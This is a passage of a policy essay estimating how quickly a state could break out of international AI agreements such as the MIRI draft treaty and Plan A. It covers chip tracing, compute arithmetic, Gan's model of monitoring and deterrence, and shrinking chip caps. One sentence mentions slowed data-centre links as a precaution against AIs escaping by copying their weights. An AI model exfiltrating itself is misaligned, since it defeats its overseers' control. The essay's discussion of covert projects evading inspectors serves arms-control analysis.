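A violator can do some of this work before it breaks any rule. How much depends on the agreement, and the two most detailed proposals differ sharply. The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, would let companies keep training better models under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together.

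| Step | Under the MIRI draft | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips and power | Mostly done already, at monitored sites | Mostly done already, and the stock grows |
| Preparing data | Probably legal | Legal |
| Small experiments | Legal up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, if the research itself is legal | Legal, with public results |
| Large experiments | Illegal above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Legal below the ceiling |
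| Further training of existing models | Illegal above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Legal below the ceiling |
| Keeping skilled staff | Legal, but only for permitted work | Legal, on work close to the best in the world |

In both proposals, governments would gather chips in large sites so that inspectors could monitor them. This makes hidden training harder, but it also shortens an open breakout, because a government that expelled the inspectors would already have its chips installed, powered and connected.

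Small experiments could help a violator more than their size suggests. Sixteen chips can complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, or about 20 runs a year, without anyone's approval. A hundred university departments with 16 chips each could do 2,000 runs a year. Small runs can't show everything about a large one, but they can rule out many bad ideas with little compute. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and want to prohibit both large runs and research that advances towards superintelligence. They would enforce the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because a forbidden experiment on 16 chips may look the same from outside as a permitted one.

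Preparation is much harder to limit under Plan A because it is nearly the same as ordinary work. Every country would have experienced teams, tested methods and models just below the ceiling. A government that broke out openly could skip most of the experiments, which is one reason Plan A also calls for data centres that the other side can destroy.

A breakout that includes a year of lawful preparation may look comfortably long even if the illegal part, the only part that inspectors can report as a violation, takes two weeks. The parties should therefore calculate both the total time and the time the illegal part takes.

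### Starting from an existing model

If a developer can continue training an existing model, the compute already used to train it is subtracted from the total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 1 percent of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer with 100,000 chips would save only a day and a half out of 145 days by starting from it. Starting from a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would save 29 days, or 20 percent, about the same share as Iran's permitted uranium saved.

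Subtracting the compute already spent on an existing model from the compute a prohibited model needs can overstate or understate the saving. A larger model needs more weights, and a developer cannot always expand an old model without losing some of its value. But an existing model can also write training examples for the new one, so it may save more compute than was used to train it.

The time falls much further if a permitted model needs only fine-tuning to become a prohibited one. If the fine-tuning takes another 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 1 percent of a 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run, 100,000 chips could do it in 35 hours. A hidden stock of 1,000 chips could do it in 145 days, but would need 40 years to train the whole model from scratch. Access to the permitted model's weights therefore matters more to a small covert project than to a government with a million chips.

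Plan A would therefore keep the strongest weights inside guarded data centres. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, describes the precautions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Guards would search people for storage devices, and connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades. A connection that took two decades to copy a one-terabyte file would carry about 1.6 kilobytes a second. The slow connections are mainly a precaution against AIs that try to escape. They would not stop a government that openly seized its own data centres, which would already have the weights.

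### AI help with research

Better AI could also shorten the experiments. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. They think the resulting feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

How much AI shortens breakout time depends on what limits the project's speed. A breakout with seven months of experiments followed by the 145-day run takes about 12 months. If AI doubles the pace of the experiments, the total falls to about eight and a half months. Even if AI made the experiments instant, the run would still take almost five months. AI could shorten the run only by finding a way to train the same model with fewer operations.

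AIs that do research also need chips to run on. A project with a million chips can spare some for them, but a project with 1,000 has to choose between running them and training its new model. If a shortage of chips is already delaying its experiments, extra researchers won't help much, whether they are people or AIs.

### Plan A's estimate for a hidden project

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself and gives its owner a decisive advantage. This assumes that China hides as many chips as it can and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI possible.

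The AI Futures Project thinks that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. Most of the traceable chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia could lead investigators to the rest. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly say that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Auditors in the chip factories would send all new chips to monitored sites, so the hidden stock could not easily grow.

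In the plan's scenario, 1.5 percent is still many chips. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If those 500,000 are 1.5 percent of China's chips, China would have about 33 million, more than 16 times its estimated total at the end of 2025.

By the formula, 500,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days, or about 175 runs of that size in 14 years. Plan A's figure is 14 years because its end point is superintelligence, which nobody in the scenario yet knows how to build. The covert project has to do the research as well as the training, and the models it trains may be far larger.

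The authors expect three other factors to slow the project down. They treat compute as a key driver of progress, so a project with few chips would advance slowly. They want regulators to steer companies towards improving models through larger training runs, which would make published research less useful to anyone short of chips. They think inspectors who monitor how people use the best legal AIs would probably notice a secret project using them for AI research.

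#### Ten years for one year's work

One reader of the plan found the estimate baffling. According to AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. The agreement takes full effect early that year, so the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence when they stop. Yet by this reader's account of the scenario, the covert project would not get there until around 2044. The reader asked why one year's work should take the project more than ten years, especially when Plan A makes AI research public and so gives the project access to nearly every new idea.

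One author replied that the covert project would have far less compute, with 500,000 chips, while about half of the world's 200 million were going to AI research and development before the deal. The author accepted that the leak of ideas was a real question, and said it was one of the main reasons for relying on larger training runs instead of better methods.

A rough calculation supports the reply. The authors have also said that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If that means a thirtieth of each company's stock, a leading company would have had about 15 million chips and used 15 million chip-years in the last year before the deal. The covert project would use 7 million chip-years in 14 years, less than half as much. If progress depended only on compute, the project would need 30 years, so the 14-year estimate already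 allows for considerable help from better ideas.

The calculation cannot show whether it allows enough for better methods. A covert project would benefit from a decade of other people's published research, and a single discovery could matter more than many chips. The paper treats large breakthroughs that need little compute as rare, and notes that researchers have long tried to copy the brain's design without success. That is some evidence, but it comes from a period with fewer researchers and much weaker AI assistants than there would be in the 2030s under Plan A. The right allowance also depends on how well regulators can hold back new methods while making research public, which nobody has tried.

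#### How firm the estimate is

The authors estimated a chance of around 10 percent that such a project would produce AI better than the top human experts by 2040 without being discovered. The project would have to both work fast enough and stay hidden, so the chance that it would finish in time if nobody were looking must be higher than 10 percent. They thought the agreement itself was much more likely to collapse or badly weaken by then, with a chance of around 50 percent.

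Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of research the plan still needs, that the team remains very uncertain about the future of AI and how to manage it. Its members also had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the plan. "More than a decade" is therefore a best guess from one group's model, and other assumptions could easily give a shorter time.

The hidden share of chips is one of those assumptions. If investigators failed to trace 1.5 percent of China's stock of about 2 million chips at the end of 2025, the hidden 30,000 could complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 16 months. If they traced 99 percent instead of 98.5, the time would rise to two years. The 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would need 22 days. Smugglers got those chips past American export controls, which is easier than hiding them from inspectors who have China's permission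 to search, and many are probably in ordinary data centres. But the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so investigators would begin without knowing how many chips they had to find.

Whether hidden chips give an advantage also depends on what other developers are doing. Under Plan A, the legal companies would keep improving their models, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. Under a complete halt, the same project could take the world lead by making modest progress each year. One of Plan A's authors has said that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give one under a halt.

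### From hours to years

The table lists the shortest times first. Unless noted, the times assume 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second per chip and cover only the training run. An open breakout by a country with a million chips could take two weeks if the country had already finished preparing. A small hidden project could take months or decades, depending mainly on whether it started from a strong model.

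| Chips (H100-equivalents) | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | Further training of a strong model, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 35 hours |
| 1 million | New model, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29 days |
| 500,000 | New model, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29 days |
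| 1,000 | Further training of a strong model, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 145 days |
| 100,000 | New model, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 145 days |
| 30,000 | New model, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 16 months |
| 100,000 | New model, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, plus experiments using four times as much | 2 years |
| 16 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5 years |
| 500,000 | Superintelligence, including research (Plan A's estimate) | More than 10 years |
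| 1,000 | New model, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 40 years |

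## Testing AI breakout time against detection and response

These times mean little unless compared with how long other countries would need to notice and stop a violation, which nobody knows. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, inspectors could not fully rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Investigators can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced. They could probably trace much of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for.

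It is easier to work out how fast detection would have to be, and Gan does this with a model of a pause. In his main example, two countries stop improving their AI for 36 months once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. One country is six months ahead. Both continue safety research, but the follower may secretly resume building stronger AI. Breakout time here is the time the follower needs to catch up.

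### How a six-month lead becomes a year

The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which economists call diffusion. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If both rates stay constant, the time needed to catch a leader that has stopped is:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG<sub>0</sub> ÷ a

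T* is the catch-up time in months, and G<sub>0</sub> is the gap in capability when the leader stops. The follower's own research adds an amount <i>a</i> each month, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. At the start, the follower gets u times as much progress from the leader's ideas as from its own.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower has kept pace six months behind, so it advances 100 ÷ 6, or 16.7, points a month. If 3.4 of those points come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, δ is 13.3 percent, u is 3.9 and T* is 12 months.

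The follower always had plenty to copy while the leader was moving, because the gap stayed wide, but once the leader stops, there is less to copy every month. The follower closes 69 points in the first six months, but by then it is advancing by only 7.5 points a month, and the last 31 points take another six months. A follower that made all 16.7 points of monthly progress through its own research would keep that pace and catch up in six months.

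The 12 months is an input to the model. It comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose his model's rates to match a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time. In his full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The model adds an account of how catch-up time changes during the pause.

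### A window that shrinks

To keep its lead, the leader has to find the violation and restart in time:

detection time + time to restart < catch-up time

If the pause is due to end before the leader would have responded, the time left in the pause replaces the left-hand side, because the leader will restart then anyway. The time to restart, which Gan sets at zero in his base case, must include any time governments spend deciding.

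The right-hand side shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 faces the same gap as at the start, but its research goes twice as fast, so it needs 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.7. Extra chips don't speed up diffusion in the model, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year.

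A fixed detection standard for inspectors would therefore stop working. If they could detect a violation within ten months, that would be fast enough at the start of the pause, provided the leader could restart in less than two months. But if the follower began cheating in month 12, it would overtake the leader more than a month before the inspectors found out.

### How much monitoring countries will pay for

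Inspectors cannot guarantee that they will find a violation by a certain date, so Gan treats detection as random. If a country is cheating, inspectors detect it at an average rate of m findings a month. A rate of 0.03 means roughly a 3 percent chance each month. The chance of detecting the violation within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>.

Whether that chance is enough to deter a country depends on what it could gain by cheating. The base case gives each country these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

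| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps to the pause while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the strongest AI and the costs of development. They also include a risk of catastrophe, which is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, but without monitoring each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did.

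If the leader detects the violation in time, it restarts and both countries race. A cheat therefore gambles between 3.2 and 1.0 when it could have had 2.5 by complying. The gamble stops being worthwhile when:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. But the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 per unit of the monitoring rate, m, so the countries will accept a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.9 months, below which deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

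| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The agreement cannot hold after month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter a violation in month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not assured, because both countries will cheat if each expects the other to.

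That is much less time than supporters of a pause have in mind. AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could gain years and potentially decades, and the pause in its Plan A would last five years.

### Deterring a breakout is not preventing one

The monitoring needed at the start of the pause would take 31 months on average to produce a finding, but the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. Inspectors would have about a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, so it would succeed about 68 percent of the time. These odds stay the same later in the pause if the countries always do the minimum monitoring required, because that minimum rises as the window shrinks. Even a low chance of detection deters cheating because the penalty for getting caught is large. A country that cheats would get an average payoff of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or 2.5, the same as it would get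 by complying.

So an agreement could pass this test and still fail the one American officials set for Iran, which was to have enough time to stop a breakout once it began. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, inspectors at the start of the pause would need a rate of ln(10) ÷ 12, or 0.19 findings a month. That is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times the most the countries would pay for. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent to make prevention affordable at the start, and by 86 percent to keep it affordable in month 24.

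In the base case, the countries could never get even a 50 percent chance of stopping a breakout without spending more than the agreement was worth to them. If they spent that full amount, a breakout that began on the first day would still succeed 51 percent of the time.

How much this matters depends on the governments. In the model, governments know the odds and care only about the average result. At the minimum level of monitoring, they are indifferent between complying and cheating, so a government that slightly overrated its own secrecy would cheat. Sensible negotiators would want a safety margin, but that would shorten the agreement. Holding the chance that cheating succeeds to 60 percent instead of 68 would bring the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to about month 10.

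### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions of the base case one or two at a time:

| Change from the base case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, two months to restart | 25.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
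| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, instead of 13 | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| Equal countries, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

#### Delay and cost

Each month the leader takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. The Iran deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions took 65 days, and a procedure that long would end this agreement before month 11. A leader that had let its research teams disperse during the pause might need longer to restart. Settling the response in advance would therefore help a lot.

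The cost of monitoring matters even more, and the base case may overstate it. At the start of the pause, monitoring uses up 57 percent of each country's gain from the agreement. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A government that took a 40 percent risk of catastrophe seriously would consider these costs small.

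But hardware in declared data centres does not detect hidden ones, and the expense of monitoring may be a smaller obstacle than the security risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. The model leaves out this risk, since its monitoring costs count only resources. If governments fear what inspectors might learn, the total burden of monitoring could easily be twice the base case, and then no agreement would be possible.

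#### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in the base case is weak. At the same level of capability, its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, and the leader could match the follower's speed with 1.7 percent of its compute. A stronger follower relies less on diffusion, so it slows down less as the gap closes. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and the agreement could not hold even at the start.

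China is probably stronger than the follower in the base case. Its estimated 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 are about a tenth of the 20.2 million chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU*. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would move at about 32 percent of the leader's speed. That puts the last workable date between month 2.5 and month 8. The comparison is rough, since the two counts may differ in dates and units. The United States also holds only part of the world's chips, so China may have more than a tenth of the leader's compute.

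If the countries are equally capable, there is no gap to close and a cheat takes the lead at once. The question is then how large a lead would be decisive. Suppose it is the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first Δ months. A country that starts cheating in month d needs this long to achieve it:

window = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>[1 + (2<sup>Δ/12</sup> − 1) ÷ 2<sup>d/12</sup>]

The 12s in the formula are the number of months research capacity takes to double. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window is 12 months at the start and 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.5), or 7.0 months, in month 12. It falls to the critical 6.9 months soon afterwards. If a nine-month lead is decisive, the agreement holds only until month 5.7.

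#### Slower diffusion

A leader can also gain time by protecting its ideas. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The results for stronger followers differ because their own research makes up for the lost diffusion, while nothing makes up for it in this case.

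Plan A would do the opposite by making AI research public, partly because AI Futures Project thinks this makes verification easier. Under the constant-speed formula, doubling the rate of diffusion would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, only slightly above the critical window. Publication would have to make monitoring much easier just to make up for the lost time.

#### Shared safety research

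An agreement can also last longer if it makes cooperation safer. In the model, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader, the chance of a catastrophe connected with a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in his payoffs, which raises the value of a shared pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.4 months, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. It still lasts longer than in the base case if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

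The model assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability, which is its weak point. AI Futures Project expects most real research to mix the two and thinks a regulator would find them very difficult to tell apart. A country could then make forbidden progress while calling it safety research, and the extra months might disappear. The group proposes making companies publish their safety work, so that rivals would share any advance in capability. That would deter a company more than a government that wanted to catch up, because the government might be glad to have the leader's results.

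### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that his numbers are illustrative and that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes in these values can greatly change the last workable date. In the base case, each country expects half the control over AI after a race. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last workable date would move earlier, to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would be month 2.9.

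The payoffs are also based on lower risks than the scenario he borrows, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. With that figure, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart and race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. By month 6.1, safety research would have lowered the risk enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat would be credible from the start, but a pause would be worth so little that the agreement could not last beyond month 0.1.

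Overtaking may not be decisive either. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow, so the leader still finishes first. The base case therefore applies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance by letting the follower disable the leader's data centres. If only finishing first counted, a breakout by the follower would not threaten the leader, but the leader might still cheat. By the formula for equal countries, with the full 18 months of progress as the decisive lead, the window for catching the leader would become too short in month 22.8. This is only four months later than in the base case, so the agreement would still be fairly short-lived.

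Pausing AI at a higher capability level would probably make the problem worse. *AI breakout time*, the September proposal based on the Iran deal, includes the same warning. Gan's example stops AI at the start of the takeoff period, while Plan A would stop it at the level of top human experts, where research in Gan's model goes ten times as fast with the same compute.

The model also leaves out false alarms. In it, every finding is true and public, and the other country acts on each one without argument. Disputes over evidence could have taken months in Iran's case, and a two-month delay is enough to cut the agreement's life by more than 40 percent.

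The most doubtful assumption is that the cheating follower secretly runs its normal research programme with all its usual compute. This makes the dates look too early. A country that openly seized all its data centres would have that much compute, but others would notice almost at once, and the leader would have most of the 12 months to restart. A hidden project would have much less compute. With only the 1.5 percent of chips that *Introducing Plan A* expects investigators to miss, the follower's own research would run at about 12 percent of its normal speed, and it would need about 26 months to catch up by the constant-speed formula. Even this estimate assumes that a small project could absorb the leader's ideas as fast as a whole national industry.

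The base case fits best where inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is doing, because a government could then use many of the centre's chips for secret research. Where inspectors can tell, whether the window shrinks depends on the stock of hidden chips. If the hidden project got no new chips, growth in the two countries' declared compute would not help it catch up faster.

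## Keeping AI breakout time long as chips and algorithms improve

In Gan's model, the time left to stop a violator shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. It would shrink even if they stopped adding chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute. To hold breakout time at a year, the parties would have to keep cutting the number of chips, slow the spread of new methods, or weaken the models a violator could start from.

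### A cap that has to keep falling

Suppose the parties want a country to need at least a year for a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the placeholder for a dangerous model. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, one H100 does about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year. The run would therefore take about 40,000 H100s a full year, so the country may hold no more than that.

If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the same model will take 1.67 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year later, and the 40,000 chips could train it in four months. To restore the one-year breakout time, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 13,000 chips.

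| Years since the start | Cap that keeps one year, threefold fall | Cap that keeps one year, sixfold fall | Breakout time if the cap stays at 40,000, threefold fall | Breakout time if the cap stays at 40,000, sixfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 13,000 | 6,600 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 6 weeks | 10 days |
| 3 | 1,500 | 180 | 2 weeks | Under 2 days |

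At the threefold rate, the cap would fall to 16 chips in about seven years, and at the sixfold rate in a little over four. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so by then someone could train the model within a year using only chips they were allowed to keep unmonitored.

The cap could be higher if a violator also had to run experiments. If these took four times as much compute as the final run, 200,000 chips would take a year to do both. But a party could do many of the experiments before it broke out, so the lower cap is safer. Both caps are far below what large countries own. China's estimated 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could finish the final run alone in about a week.

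### How fast the compute requirement falls

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, an unsigned summary of research on the subject, says that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimates Barnett cites range from 3 to 60 times a year. The estimates probably differ partly because of what they count, such as whether they include better data and the further training that follows the main run.

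After two years, the cap would be about 12,000 chips at the slowest of these rates, 1,400 at 5.3 times a year, and 11 at 60 times a year. If the parties wrote a schedule of cuts into the treaty and underestimated the rate, breakout time would fall below a year without anyone breaking a rule. If they overestimated it, they would scrap valuable chips unnecessarily.

An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Another jump as large as the transformer's, a factor of 7.2, would equal about two years of ordinary progress all at once. It would reduce a one-year breakout time to seven weeks, and the parties would have to cut the cap from 40,000 to 5,500 to make up for it. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than steady progress because jumps might come with little warning.

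Chips improve too. CNAS, a national-security think tank, notes that better hardware and better methods together quickly reduce the cost of matching what was recently a leading model. The parties can allow for better hardware by counting H100-equivalents instead of chips. A country that replaced its old chips with ones three times as fast could then keep only a third as many.

### Cutting the stock

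To get down to 40,000 H100-equivalents, China would have to give up 98 percent of its stock. An H100 costs $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A's controls. At that price, replacing the lost computing power would cost about $78 billion, though this is a rough figure because many of China's chips are other types. China would also no longer be able to run existing AI models on those chips. A year later, at the threefold rate, it would have to scrap two-thirds of what was left.

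Cutting the declared stock helps less as hidden chips make up more of what remains. If investigators missed 1.5 percent of China's chips, those 30,000 chips would exceed the cap of 13,000 after one year, so even scrapping every declared chip could not restore the one-year breakout time. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are answering the objection that tracing old chips is pointless because new ones will soon outnumber them.

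The parties could also let countries keep their chips but make the chips harder to combine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests building limits into the hardware, for instance so that chips work only in small, fixed groups or stop after a set amount of training. A country could still use its chips for everyday AI. But the paper acknowledges that some of this technology is not ready, and a government that seized the chips could try to remove the limits. Breakout time would then depend on how long removing them took, much as Iran's depended on how long workers would need to reinstall stored centrifuges.

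### Controlling production

New chips are easier to control than old ones because few companies can make them. MIRI's technical governance team notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the leading processors in a couple of plants and that three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those processors need. The Dutch company ASML builds only about 60 essential lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide. MIRI thinks if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, nobody outside could produce state-of-the-art chips.

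A production cap would stop the stock of chips from growing, and ending production would gradually shrink it as chips break down or become obsolete. But the stock would shrink too slowly to offset better algorithms. If chips lasted five years on average, a country would lose about a fifth of its stock each year, while offsetting a threefold gain in efficiency would require losing two-thirds.

Some readers of Plan A want to go further and destroy the chip factories, the lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and then disperse the engineers. This would prevent a quick return to mass production. One of the plan's authors thought it might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about what a hidden project could do in the meantime. By 2040, such a project might have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold. With 1,000 chips, the run that takes 40 years using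 today's methods would take four years after a tenfold improvement and less than five months after a hundredfold one.

Plan A lets the number of chips grow. Its scenario caps growth in compute at a factor of four a year, and by 2032 the United States may have 5 billion H100-equivalents. By the formula, those chips would do 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four minutes. No real training run could use so many chips at once, but Plan A clearly does not rely on a shortage of chips to prevent an open breakout. Larsen reports that Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the rules collapsed.

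Larsen suggests studying a version of the plan that mainly limits compute, and says it might be easier to enforce. One contributor to Plan A prefers such a version and guesses that tight limits on the chip supply alone would provide 15 to 30 years, even if methods kept improving. But if methods improved threefold each year, 15 years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 14 million. The guess can be right only if a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods.

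### Would methods keep improving under a pause?

There is some evidence that it would. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* reports that when researchers tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models, the combined saving in compute was less than tenfold. Threefold gains every year for eleven years would have produced a saving of more than 100,000-fold, so most of the measured progress must have come from elsewhere. The summary attributes this to many innovations saving little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. Some researchers also model progress in methods as proportional to the growth of compute, although their experimental evidence is limited.

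If that is right, a ban on large runs would greatly slow progress, because developers could not find out which ideas worked at scale. Small hidden projects would also gain little from other people's discoveries. But a government that openly seized 40,000 chips would be training at scale, so it would get the full benefit of any method already known. And people working on small runs may still come up with ideas that help only in large ones.

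Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive advance towards human-level AI to come from researchers who work on toy models and publish their results. He thinks this work is the current bottleneck. Once they find the new approach, he believes, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train superintelligence from scratch. A pause on large training runs would do little to prevent that, and a cap of a few thousand chips would probably not help either.

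The two views disagree more about the future than the past. Most gains so far may well have depended on scale, but that is weak evidence about whether a completely different, untried approach would too. Existing models could help researchers look for one, since most proposals for a pause would leave those models in use. Countries outside the agreement could also continue their research. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage through research.

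A pause would probably slow steady progress without stopping it. If the compute needed then fell by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the cap would be 17,600 chips after two years instead of 4,400, and it would take about 19 years instead of seven to fall to 16 chips. The parties would still need a way to respond to a sudden jump in progress, because no annual rate can account for one.

### Banning research or publishing it

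The MIRI draft bans research because of the shrinking cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that has to be watched. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

Under the draft, members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue would risk arrest. Auditors would work inside some organisations, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used no unfamiliar methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make it more expensive for other countries to hire them.

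Plan A seeks to delay superintelligence, on the view that people can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants some progress every year, but at a more regular pace. Regulators would therefore favour progress that is hard to copy, such as large libraries of practice tasks, or chips and software designed for each other. They would discourage ideas that anyone can pick up from a paper, such as a new model design. Companies would have to publish their research, so they would have less to gain from discovering a powerful method first.

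One critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks publication would have the opposite effect, because researchers have made progress mainly by sharing their ideas, as Google did with the transformer. He would allow only people with security clearances to learn about advanced methods and would prosecute anyone who passed them on, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, but was open to them if governments were willing to impose them.

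Another reader pointed out that even if the two governments kept methods secret between themselves, having American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories would let both governments learn of any very efficient method, and each could secretly use it. The critic accepted that this would be very bad but still preferred it to publication, which would give the method to everyone.

Publication makes rules easier to enforce. A researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that if outsiders could see everything a company's researchers see, they could check whether the company was following the rules. She also thinks companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

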